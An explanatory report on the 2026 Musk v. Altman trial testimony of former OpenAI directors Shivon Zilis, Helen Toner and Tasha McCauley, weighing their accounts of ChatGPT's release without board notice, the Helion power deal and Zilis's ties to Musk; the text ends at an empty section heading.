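# Testimony by Shivon Zilis and other former OpenAI directors on board oversight and Sam Altman's candor

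## OpenAI's board, the firing of Sam Altman and Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT. A nonprofit corporation controls it, and the nonprofit's directors had the legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. They did so on 17 November 2023, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him were leaving the board.

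In May 2026, three former OpenAI directors testified before a federal jury in Oakland, California, about how Sam Altman had dealt with the company's nonprofit board. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had sued the company. Shivon Zilis testified in person, while Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley appeared in recordings. They said that the board was not told in advance about ChatGPT's release, and Toner and McCauley explained why they had wanted Altman removed. They disputed Altman's candor, meaning whether he told the board fully and accurately what it needed to know. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and never ruled on Altman's candor.

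### How a charity came to control a company

The arrangement arose because OpenAI needed more money. Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would not serve "the private gain of any person", and Musk gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow", but the other three seemed to prefer a for-profit affiliate. Musk left the board in February 2018. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) and treated it as largely undisputed.

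In March 2019 OpenAI announced a new company, OpenAI LP. It was a limited partnership in which the nonprofit had control as the general partner, and investors and employees shared in the returns as limited partners. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond the caps belonged to the nonprofit. All investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, came ahead of their own returns.

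The caps were loose, since the nonprofit would receive its share only after investors' returns passed $250 billion. But the nonprofit did have legal control. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. Although an investor of that size would normally expect a board seat, Microsoft had none on the nonprofit board, as the Fletcher School at Tufts University has pointed out.

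OpenAI also allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake in the company at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI used the term "independent directors" for board members from outside the company who held no equity in it.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers had hired as an expert, told the jury that directors of a nonprofit oversee the people who manage it, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important part of that role, and that directors may dismiss a chief executive if they conclude that he or she is not advancing the mission. According to *Non-profit motives*, a magazine article from the week after the firing, OpenAI's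 bylaws let a majority of directors add or remove board members, and the board was to determine when OpenAI had achieved AGI.

The same article calls the board "answerable only to itself", which is a little too strong. A nonprofit has no shareholders to vote out its directors, but state attorneys general can enforce a charity's purpose in court. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over Musk's case, held in January 2026 that a donor in Musk's position could also sue.

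The directors' main weakness was that much of their information about products, deals and safety reviews came from the executives they had to judge. After the 2019 announcement, OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed into the new company, so the work the board oversaw took place outside the nonprofit. The board could dismiss a chief executive, but it could not stop the staff from leaving with him.

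OpenAI replaced this structure on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, took a 26% stake in a new for-profit corporation and appoints its directors, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Investors now hold ordinary stock, with no cap on their returns.

### Who sat on the board

Nine people were directors when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and six when the board fired Altman.

| Director | 30 Nov 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | March 2023 (after Zilis left) | 17 Nov 2023 (the firing) | Vote on the firing | After Altman's return |
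|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, chief executive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Took no part | Chief executive again, at first without a board seat |
| Greg Brockman, president and board chair | Yes | Yes | Yes | Took no part | President again, without a board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist | Yes | Yes | Yes | For | Left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo, head of the website Quora (independent) | Yes | Yes | Yes | For | Stayed |
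| Tasha McCauley, technology entrepreneur (independent) | Yes | Yes | Yes | For | Left the board |
| Helen Toner, Georgetown University (independent) | Yes | Yes | Yes | For | Left the board |
| Shivon Zilis, executive at Musk's companies | Yes | No | No | | |
| Reid Hoffman, investor and Microsoft director | Yes | No | No | | |
| Will Hurd, former US congressman | Yes | Yes | No | | |

McCauley joined the board in November 2018 and Toner in late 2021. Reports of the trial differ on when Zilis joined. Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, reported that she joined in 2020, but OpenAI's own list of directors from 11 March 2019 already included her. She resigned in March 2023. Hoffman served from March 2019 to February 2023, according to Musk's complaint, as summarized in Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*. Hurd joined in 2021 and left in mid-2023 to run for president.

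Nobody had filled the seats left by these departures by November, so the board had six members instead of nine, and a majority took four votes instead of five. The three independent directors therefore needed only one of the three insiders to reach a majority, and Sutskever joined them.

### Five days in November 2023

Altman learned of his firing on a video call on Friday 17 November. OpenAI (2023) said in a statement the same day that, after "a deliberative review process", the board had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". The company said the board had lost confidence in his ability to lead it, but gave no example of what he had said or left out.

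Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but wanted him to stay in his job at the company. He resigned within hours, telling employees in a note, "Based on today's news, I quit" (Fortune, 2023).

Toner called the weekend that followed "chaotic". On Sunday the board replaced Murati as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them, and employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless every director resigned. Late on Tuesday 21 November, California time, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. (It was already the 22nd on the east coast, so accounts give both dates.) Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, alongside two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, and was still a director after the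 2025 restructuring.

### What Musk claimed

Musk filed the lawsuit in August 2024, when he already had a competing AI company, xAI. He sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI's corporate entities and Microsoft. His November 2024 complaint contained 26 claims. Only two were left by the time the court picked a jury, according to *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026).

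One claim was breach of charitable trust. Under the law that Judge Gonzalez Rogers applied, someone who gives money to a charity for a specific purpose can create a trust that requires the charity to use the money for that purpose. A gift for the charity's general purposes creates no trust. Musk said he had donated on the conditions that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had made a general gift. The other claim, unjust enrichment, was that the defendants had received a benefit at Musk's expense and had no right to keep it. Microsoft was a defendant because Musk accused it of knowingly helping OpenAI's leaders breach their duties.

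Musk asked for as much as $134 billion, which would go to OpenAI's charitable arm and not to him. He had donated $38 million, and he based the larger figure on a share of OpenAI's later value. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), his damages expert attributed 50 to 75 percent of that value to his contributions. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the 2025 conversion. The jury's verdict was advisory, and the judge would make the final decision on the claims and any remedy.

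All the defendants denied wrongdoing. According to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI*, OpenAI argued that it had spent Musk's money "exactly as intended" and that he sued out of jealousy and regret at having walked away. Microsoft's lawyer told the jury that Musk changed his position on OpenAI's nonprofit status only once ChatGPT was a success.

### Why Altman's honesty came into it

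Musk's lawyers devoted "significant time" to Altman's firing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. It is not obvious that a dispute over a charity's assets should involve how its chief executive treated the board six years after the alleged promises.

Much of the case depended on whether the jury believed Altman or Musk, who gave rival accounts on the witness stand. The jury had to decide, for example, what to make of an exchange in September 2017, when Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the nonprofit and Altman answered, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Testimony from former colleagues who had found Altman untruthful was therefore useful to Musk. His lawyer Steven Molo put that testimony to Altman in cross-examination and, DW reported, asked him, "Have you misled people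 when you do business?"

The firing also mattered to Musk's claims about the charity. OpenAI has always said that the nonprofit governs and controls the company. If the directors did not know what the company was doing, that control was mostly nominal, and Musk could argue that the charity had lost control of its own assets well before any formal conversion. He had made a related argument in an earlier complaint, reproduced by HackerNoon (2024), which alleged that Altman and Microsoft had forced out a majority of the board in November 2023 and installed "underqualified and compliant allies". Musk was also asking the judge to remove Altman, so evidence that an earlier board had found cause to do the same was relevant to the remedy.

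Still, this kind of evidence had limited value for Musk's case. Even if Altman withheld information from the board in 2022 and 2023, that would not show that he had accepted conditions on Musk's donations, and the directors' testimony about him could not show that Musk had sued in time.

### Live witnesses and recorded ones

Zilis testified on Wednesday 6 May 2026. Later that day the court played the first part of Toner's deposition. The rest was due on Thursday 7 May, when the jury also saw segments of McCauley's deposition.

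A deposition is sworn questioning by lawyers before trial, with no jury present, recorded by a court reporter and often on video. Each side picks the passages it wants to use at trial, and the other side can object. In March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the disputed passages. It cut the parts of McCauley's deposition that quoted a Wall Street Journal article about the firing because the article was hearsay, meaning a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof that what it says is true. It allowed questions about an article that Toner and McCauley had written in The Economist.

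The jurors therefore saw a selection, which the lawyers had reason to keep short because their time was limited. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) limited Musk and the OpenAI defendants to 24 hours each for their whole case, including opening and closing arguments.

The bigger difference is that the other side could question Zilis in front of the jury, but not Toner or McCauley, whose testimony was recorded. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, cross-examined Zilis at length and repeatedly read out passages from Zilis's deposition that Eddy thought did not match her answers. Toner and McCauley could not be confronted in this way, or asked about exhibits and witnesses that had come up since their depositions. This is no reason to think their answers less truthful, since they gave them under the same oath, but any challenge had to come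 from the questions asked at the depositions or from other evidence at the trial.

All three women were directors when ChatGPT came out, but Zilis had left the board eight months before it fired Altman. Of the three, only Toner and McCauley took part in that decision and could speak firsthand about the reasons for it.

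## What the directors said about the release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In a later court filing against Musk, OpenAI (2025) said the chatbot drew users "on an unprecedented scale". Zilis, Toner and McCauley agreed on the board's lack of warning in more detail than on any other point, which makes it a good test of the value of their evidence.

### The three accounts

Zilis told the jury that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT's release "without any semblance of board communication". Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*, The Verge's live coverage of the trial, that this was the first concern about Altman she had raised inside the company. According to AIChief's *Zilis says she had concerns about Altman that she raised*, a short repost of The Verge's coverage,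 the directors discussed it at a board meeting, and Zilis said that nobody had discussed the "broad release" with the board. If that wording is close to hers, she may have known that OpenAI had a chatbot but not that the public was about to get it.

Reports differ on Zilis's wording. Business Insider, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, has her saying only that the board "raised concern". She probably said "extreme concern", since Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) also has that phrase. But Khaleej Times presents the remark as a glimpse of turmoil while OpenAI was preparing the release. That can't be right if the rest of her testimony is accurate, because the directors could hardly have objected in advance to a release nobody had told them about. The meeting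 must have taken place after the launch and before Zilis left the board in March 2023. The trial coverage gives no date for it and mentions no minutes.

Toner said she found out about the release from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed ..." She took it as a sign that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role", Robertson and colleagues reported. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) gives the same version. Business Insider instead reported that Toner first heard of the release when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. The two versions could both be true if that director passed the question on to Toner and she also saw the screenshots, and she did not hear of the release from Altman in either.

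In McCauley's 2025 deposition, a lawyer went through a list of incidents and asked whether each was among those that had led the board to fire Altman. One was Altman's "failure to inform the board prior to ChatGPT's release", and McCauley said "Yes". Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, published this exchange after the court unsealed parts of the depositions. Because the lawyer supplied the words, her answer is good evidence that the release counted against Altman, but only weak evidence of how much. She explained more fully why it mattered in testimony reported in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She said the board's mandate was to oversee the for-profit company beneath it, and "our primary way to do that was being called into question." She meant the information that executives gave the directors, which she said they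 could not trust enough to make informed decisions.

All three directors agree on the basic fact, and it's hard to think of a motive they would all have shared for inventing it. Toner and McCauley voted to fire Altman and have since defended that decision in public. Zilis had no part in the firing and so had no need to justify it, but she works for Musk and is close to him, which gave her a different reason to criticize Altman.

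Toner had given the same account in May 2024 on The TED AI Show, a podcast, where she said that the board "was not informed in advance" about ChatGPT and had learned of it on Twitter. That was before her deposition and two years before the jury saw it. The core of her story did not change, which is some evidence that it is accurate, though weaker evidence than a note or an email from December 2022 would be. By the time of the deposition she had a public version to be consistent with, and a witness can consistently repeat a mistaken memory. In court she added that she had not been surprised, which makes the episode sound less dramatic than it did on the podcast, where she used it as an example of how Altman had withheld information from the board.

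Zilis's "extreme concern" is harder to confirm. In the trial coverage, neither Toner nor McCauley describes a meeting at which every director protested. The board also did little about the release, as far as the testimony shows. Altman stayed in his job for almost another year, and in 2023 Zilis herself voted to approve Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI. When the board did fire him, the release was a small part of the case. Robertson and colleagues reported Toner's testimony that the cause was a pattern of behavior and not any one action. Field and Lopatto (2026), in a later part of the same live coverage, summarized the testimony as being mainly about Altman's interest in the OpenAI Startup Fund and mentioned ChatGPT last. The directors may well have been angry in December 2022, but the release seems to have become a reason to dismiss Altman only once there were other incidents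 as well.

### ChatGPT or GPT-4?

In one account of Toner's deposition, her complaint is about a different product. Local News Matters reported that after the release of "ChatGPT-4" she was concerned that the board "did not know about it beforehand", and that she learned that Microsoft had released a version without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed potentially risky models before release. OpenAI never released a model called ChatGPT-4. The reporter presumably meant GPT-4, a language model that came out in March 2023, more than three months after the ChatGPT chatbot, which first ran on an older model.

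The mix-up matters because Toner said in her deposition that OpenAI had demonstrated GPT-4 to the board in the summer of 2022, as Heath's excerpts show. If her complaint was about GPT-4, it would be much weaker, because she had seen the model in action more than six months before its release. She could still object that nobody had told her the release date.

Toner was almost certainly talking about ChatGPT. Local News Matters links her remark about being used to the board not being informed to "ChatGPT-4", but The Verge and Daily Journal both link it to the launch of ChatGPT, and on the podcast she was also talking about November 2022. The part about Microsoft does concern GPT-4, since the list of incidents put to McCauley included a test of GPT-4 in India without review by the joint safety board. Most likely, Toner spoke about the two releases close together and the reporter merged them.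 If so, the employee's question in Business Insider's version may also have been about the Microsoft release, which would explain why The Verge mentions only the screenshots.

Confusing ChatGPT with GPT-4 is an easy mistake, and people much closer to events have made it. Heath quotes a draft chapter of a book that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was co-writing in 2023. According to the draft, Altman demonstrated "a forthcoming release of ChatGPT powered by GPT-4" at a dinner at Bill Gates's house in August 2022. The version of ChatGPT released that November did not use GPT-4.

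### Who was "the board"?

Taken literally, the claim that the board did not know is false. Three of the nine directors at the time, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, ran the company, and it's not credible that they were unaware of the launch. The "entire board" also can't have voiced extreme concern, because the board included Altman, and the concern was about his own failure to inform it.

Zilis and Toner must have meant the other six directors: Toner, McCauley, Zilis, Adam D'Angelo, Reid Hoffman and Will Hurd. Only Toner, McCauley and Zilis gave the evidence described here. The trial coverage includes nothing from D'Angelo, Hoffman or Hurd about when they learned of the release. They may have been equally uninformed, but that inference relies on Zilis's word "entire" and on Toner speaking for the whole board, and each witness could speak firsthand only about what she herself had known.

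The board was not informed of the release just because the three insiders, a third of its members, knew about it. The insiders were full directors and voted like the rest. In 2022, for instance, some directors wanted Zilis to leave because of her ties to Musk, and Brockman testified that he and Altman voted to keep her, according to *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). But a board is there to supervise the executives, and executives who keep something among themselves have not informed their supervisors. If their own knowledge counted as the board's, a company with managers on its board could never leave that board uninformed.

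Altman was not the only board member who could have told the others about the launch, which also complicates the directors' account. Brockman chaired the board, and a chairman would normally be at least as responsible as the chief executive for keeping the other members informed. Sutskever could have told them too. Yet the lawyer asked McCauley about "Mr. Altman's failure", and Toner drew her conclusion about Altman alone. A year later Sutskever voted with Toner and McCauley to dismiss Altman, partly for not telling the board, though Sutskever presumably hadn't told them either. It's reasonable to hold Altman chiefly responsible because he was the chief executive. But if all three insiders failed to mention the launch, it seems more likely that the management team didn't think to tell the other directors than that Altman concealed it.

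### Did anyone have to tell them?

In the trial coverage, no witness names a rule that Altman broke by releasing ChatGPT without notice. OpenAI's Charter sets out principles about safety and sharing the benefits of AGI, but it does not require the company to notify the directors of a release or get their approval. The release also involved none of the board's best-known powers, such as deciding when OpenAI had achieved AGI.

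A board would not normally decide when to launch a product, since that is management and not oversight. But The Mendocino Voice reported that Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, said it was unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of the facts. By that standard, Altman did not need the directors' permission to release ChatGPT, and the question is whether they needed to know about it.

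The evidence about OpenAI's earlier practice is mixed. The demonstration of GPT-4 shows that managers sometimes showed the directors an important model long before its release. Toner said that D'Angelo began to take his duties as a director more seriously after seeing it, because the technology seemed to be advancing. But she also said she was used to not being informed, which suggests that OpenAI had no settled practice of announcing releases to the board. This makes it less likely that ChatGPT was a special act of concealment, but it supports her broader complaint that the company habitually left the board uninformed.

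Testimony that the directors were not informed of ChatGPT's release does not show that OpenAI released it without proper oversight. In the list of incidents that the lawyer read to McCauley, the only complaint about ChatGPT is that Altman did not inform the board. Three other items concern safety reviews of GPT-4 and its later versions, which reviewers allegedly did not carry out or Altman allegedly misdescribed. In the trial coverage, none of the three women claims that ChatGPT skipped a safety review it should have had, or that the directors would have stopped the release if they had known. Toner did testify, as Local News Matters reported, that Altman did not give the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. That charge is more serious, but the ChatGPT release is weak evidence for it.

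### The research preview

A strong innocent explanation for the silence is that OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be important. The company announced it as a free research preview through which it hoped to collect feedback. ChatGPT ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022, and outside developers could already pay to use similar models. OpenAI's next big release was supposed to be GPT-4, which the directors had seen.

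Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that some employees had run a betting pool on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and ChatGPT passed a million users in five days. They also reported that many employees who weren't working on the launch, including some in safety roles, didn't notice it.

If so, Altman either decided that the directors didn't need to hear about a free trial of an old model or never considered telling them, rather than hiding a historic product from them. Directors of most companies don't hear about every product in advance and wouldn't want to. When Zilis called the release "that whole massive thing", she was describing what ChatGPT became. On 29 November, the staff's best guess was that it would not be massive. The explanation also weakens Toner's conclusion about Altman's motives, because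 failing to mention something that seems trivial is very weak evidence of whether a person is willing to be supervised.

The complaint still has some merit. According to Hao and Warzel, OpenAI's leaders hurried the chatbot out after hearing that Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, was working on one of its own. The Charter expresses concern about competitive races that leave too little time for safety. A decision to release a product early to beat a competitor was therefore of some interest to a board charged with upholding the Charter, even if everyone expected the product to flop. Altman could have told the directors in a short email.

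The research preview explanation offers a reason Altman might not have informed the outside directors, but no reason to think he did. Toner could accept it and still maintain that his silence was typical. Her argument would then depend on the other incidents. If Altman was candid with the board about GPT-4 Turbo and the Startup Fund, the ChatGPT episode was at worst a lapse of judgment. Otherwise, it looks like an early and fairly mild example of a wider lack of candor.

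### What Altman said under oath

Altman testified on 12 May 2026, after the jury had heard all three women. The press accounts of his testimony do not report him being asked, or saying, whether he had told the board that ChatGPT was coming. Nor do they report him giving the research-preview explanation. He mentioned ChatGPT in other contexts, saying, for example, that its introduction had made clear that OpenAI needed a lot more computing power (Lopatto and Field, 2026, in The Verge's live coverage).

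Altman did reject the directors' criticism in general terms. When Musk's lawyer Molo asked him about Toner's and McCauley's testimony, Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that he attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. He told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to MEXC's *Altman denies deception as Musk trial puts OpenAI’s future on the line* (2026).

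In that last sentence, Altman denies intent. His denial is compatible with everything the three women said about the release, since a chief executive can leave directors uninformed without trying to deceive them. Molo does not seem to have pressed the point. He spent his time on broader questions, such as whether Altman always told the truth. WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* quotes several of them. "I'm sure there is some time in my life where I have not," Altman answered. It would have been harder for him to give a harmless answer to a narrower question about what he had told the outside directors before 30 November 2022 and why.

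## Shivon Zilis as a witness: the Helion deal and her ties to Musk

Zilis said the first concern about Altman that she raised inside OpenAI was ChatGPT's release. Another was a proposal to buy power from Helion, a company in which Altman and Brockman had both invested. In the press accounts of the cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy concentrated on Zilis's ties to Musk, her votes as a director and her memory, and did not dispute either complaint. This approach made sense in a trial that Judge Gonzalez Rogers said "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility*, 2026).

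### The Helion deal

Helion is trying to generate electricity by nuclear fusion. WIRED noted that it did not yet sell energy to anyone at the time of the trial. While Zilis was a director, and so no later than March 2023, OpenAI's board considered a large agreement for Helion to supply OpenAI with power.

Zilis told the jury that people at OpenAI expected electricity to limit future models more than staff, chips or software would. She did not oppose the company's search for power, but she objected to Helion as the supplier. Its technology was "still speculative and not yet proven or commercialized", as Luciano-Adams reported. The idea "felt super out of left field", and she wondered why OpenAI wanted to place a "major bet" on it, according to Robertson and colleagues. She considered the deal an outlier among those the board had reviewed. AIChief quotes her as saying it was "probably the only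 time" she remembered such a feeling "in the pit of my stomach", and that she voiced her concerns.

Altman had a significant stake in Helion and chaired its board until recently, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Brockman was also an investor. The usual safeguard when executives have a personal interest in a deal is for them to disclose it and leave the decision to others, which seems to have happened here. Local News Matters reported that the board knew about both men's interests and that neither voted on the deal.

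Zilis said the discussions about Helion lacked "candor" and "substance", and she could be right even though the board knew about the stakes in the company. A director can know that the chief executive owns part of a supplier and still hear too little about whether its reactors will work. A chief executive who abstains from the vote can also still propose the deal and argue for it. But the trial coverage gives no example of a fact about Helion that Altman hid or misstated, so the episode is decent evidence that he had a conflict of interest but weak evidence that he misled anyone about it.

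Brockman testified that the Helion deal is a "non-binding" roadmap for future agreements. If so, it did not oblige OpenAI to buy anything, and "major bet" is too strong. But Brockman was speaking in 2026, and the proposal Zilis saw at least three years earlier may have had different terms. He is also an investor in Helion and a defendant in the case, so his description should be treated with some caution.

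Musk's lawyers presented Helion as one of several such cases. Altman testified that he had a $600 million stake in the payments company Stripe and was an investor in Reddit and the chip maker Cerebras, all of which have deals with OpenAI. These investments help explain why a director might worry about his outside interests. In the trial coverage, though, Helion is the only one of these deals that Zilis criticized.

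### Working for both sides

After Yale, Zilis worked at IBM and then in venture capital at Bloomberg, where she invested in AI companies. In OpenAI's early days, Brockman, a friend since 2013, offered her the job of chief operating officer. She thought a company without products didn't need one and offered to advise it for free, 10 hours a week. She met Musk through OpenAI in 2016, and from 2017 she worked for him on what she called his "entire AI portfolio: Tesla, Neuralink, and OpenAI". She is still an executive at Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company. Musk called her a "chief of staff", a title she rejects.

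When the founders began to argue about money and control in 2017, Zilis was advising OpenAI while working for its main donor. She carried messages between them because they were "kind of bad at speaking to each other sometimes". She said her goal was "maximum possible achievable alignment between the parties".

Zilis's messages suggest she was closer to Musk than to the others. On 20 August 2017 she wrote that a $5 million payment to OpenAI was on hold and that the company would probably realize it that week. On 1 September, Musk told Brockman and Sutskever about the hold. She also wrote to Sam Teller, another Musk employee, that she had not told the OpenAI team about an idea to give Musk control of the nonprofit by putting her, Teller and Musk's money manager on its board. *Musk's biggest loyalist became his biggest liability* (Lopatto, 2026), a highly critical column in The Verge, cites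 both messages as evidence that Zilis routinely withheld information from OpenAI on Musk's behalf.

### "Close and friendly"

Eddy's best-known exhibit was a text from February 2018, when Musk was leaving OpenAI's board. In it, Zilis asked Musk whether she should distance herself from OpenAI or stay "close and friendly" "to keep info flowing". She wrote that the "trust game is about to get tricky" and asked for guidance on "how to do right by you". Musk told her to stay close and friendly, and said he would try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla.

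Zilis told the jury that she had been asking whether "in his heart of hearts, he wanted to continue". She said Musk and the other founders were going through a "weird half breakup", but they were still meeting and he was still donating. Her account explains why she was unsure where Musk stood, but not the phrase "to keep info flowing", which gives a reason for staying close. Musk's own explanation, that he "wanted to know what's going on", fits that phrase better. He gave it in his testimony, according to *How Shivon Zilis Operated as Elon Musk's OpenAI Insider*, a WIRED report.

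The text is less damaging than it first looks, because Zilis was not yet a director. She worked for Musk, and the other founders knew it and used her to reach him. OpenAI's lawyers argued that she kept Musk informed of the company's decisions after he left, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that one of them, William Savitt, said her relationship with Musk put her in a position to pass him information, "which she did". Zilis told the jury that funneling information to Musk was "certainly not" part of her job while she served on the board, and that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with him once she had joined it.

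The trial coverage contains much less evidence of leaks from her years as a director than from 2017 and 2018. The main item is a text in which she told Musk that OpenAI's structure after the Microsoft deal was not "maximum profit" and that Microsoft was not in control. She was probably replying to his Twitter post of 17 February 2023, in which he called OpenAI a "maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". If so, she was still a director when she discussed with Musk a deal she had voted for, which contradicts her testimony. But she was defending OpenAI to him, which an informant would be unlikely to do.

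Shown this text in court, Zilis said she could see it but "it's not in my neurons".

### Different answers at the deposition

Zilis's memory was a problem more generally. After the court had played two clips of her deposition, Lopatto noted in the live coverage that Zilis's answers were "often slightly different" from those she had given in it. For example, she explained the 2018 text in court by citing a "half breakup" that she had not remembered at her deposition.

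Zilis said that she had since reviewed the documents many times. Eddy remarked that her "long-lost memories" had been recovered, and the judge sustained an objection from Musk's lawyers. Rereading old messages can bring back memories, and lawyers routinely show witnesses documents before a trial. But someone who rereads her own messages several times may also infer what she must have meant and mistake the inference for a memory. Lopatto observed that the recovered memories tended to help Musk.

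At her deposition, Zilis said she left the board because of a phone call from Altman, but at trial she no longer remembered the call. Reviewing documents is a good explanation for why a witness would remember more, but a poor explanation for why Zilis forgot the call.

At least one of her answers is also hard to reconcile with her emails. Gold reports in *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness* (CNN) that, under questioning by Musk's lawyers, she said the founders had never discussed replacing the nonprofit with a for-profit corporation. Yet one of her emails listed an option to "switch to for profit in next couple of weeks", and another, to Altman, included the option of rolling all of OpenAI into a for-profit company with a public mission. She might say that these were ideas on a list and that the founders never took them up as a group, but "never discussed" is still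 too strong.

The discrepancies in the trial coverage are mostly about Musk, his plans and Zilis's dealings with him, and none concerns ChatGPT or Helion. They are a good reason to be careful about relying on her memory in general, but they don't directly contradict what she said about Altman.

### What she did not tell the board

Zilis gave birth to twins in 2021, while she was an OpenAI director. Musk was the father, and she did not tell the board. In July 2022 Business Insider told her it would report this. She called her own father, who hadn't known either, and then Altman. Local News Matters reported that she told Brockman as well, but Brockman testified that he learned it from the press.

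Zilis explained that Musk had offered to be a sperm donor and that she had signed a confidentiality agreement. She said that people close to Musk face serious security risks and that, if he was only a donor, "it didn't seem fair to put that burden on" the children, as quoted in Newswav's *Mother of 4 of Elon Musk's kids takes the stand*. Their relationship later changed, and they now have four children and live together when traveling and when he is in Austin, where she is based.

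When the board considered whether Zilis should stay, Brockman and Altman voted to keep her. She had told Brockman that her relationship with Musk was "entirely platonic" and that she had conceived by IVF. Brockman testified, "We trusted her to keep the [Musk] conflict under control." In court, Zilis described a romantic "one-off" with Musk soon after they met, which "entirely platonic" omitted, even if it was true of the relationship in 2022.

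This is awkward for Zilis, who complained about Altman's candor. A board needs to know about a director's close personal tie to a former co-founder who also ran an AI program at Tesla. She had much better reasons for secrecy than most people with a conflict of interest, and she owed nobody the medical details. But she could have told the chairman that she had a personal conflict involving Musk, or resigned without saying why. The board knew about Altman's interest in Helion when it considered that deal, but it learned of her conflict because a news outlet was about to publish it.

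Altman and Brockman have little reason to complain about her ties to Musk either, since they knew of them from July 2022 and chose to keep her. Altman also found them useful. On 9 February 2023 he texted her to ask whether it would be a "good idea for me to tweet something nice about Elon", according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Secretly Texted Musk's Baby Mama for Help*.

### Her votes for Microsoft

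As a director, Zilis voted for multibillion-dollar deals with Microsoft in 2021 and 2023. Musk said the other founders "stole the charity" with the 2023 deal, in which Microsoft invested $10 billion and gained more rights to OpenAI's technology. Eddy made sure the jury knew that Zilis, Musk's own witness, had approved that deal.

Zilis answered that she had changed her mind. Gold reported that she attributed this partly to Musk's criticism of the investment and partly to the role of Microsoft's Satya Nadella in restoring Altman after his November 2023 firing. Nadella had said at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she found "terrifying". She was also troubled that directors who had voted to fire Altman lost their seats, and that the law firm OpenAI hired to investigate did not, in her view, tell the public what had happened. She said the safeguards the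 nonprofit was supposed to provide had been "ripped out or lost its teeth".

Zilis could reasonably have changed her mind about the deal after seeing how Microsoft behaved in a crisis. Her text to Musk shows that she thought Microsoft was not in control when she wrote it, but only her word supports the rest of her account. She says Musk's criticism helped change her mind, so her present view of Microsoft is not independent of his.

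The votes hurt Musk's case more than they hurt her evidence about Altman. In the trial coverage, she does not claim that Altman misled her about Microsoft's terms, so the votes do not contradict her on that point. They also slightly support her testimony that her relationship with Musk did not affect her conduct as a director and that her allegiance was to "the best outcome of AI for humanity". A director who was simply following Musk's wishes would probably not have approved a deal that he attacked within weeks.

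### Leaving the board

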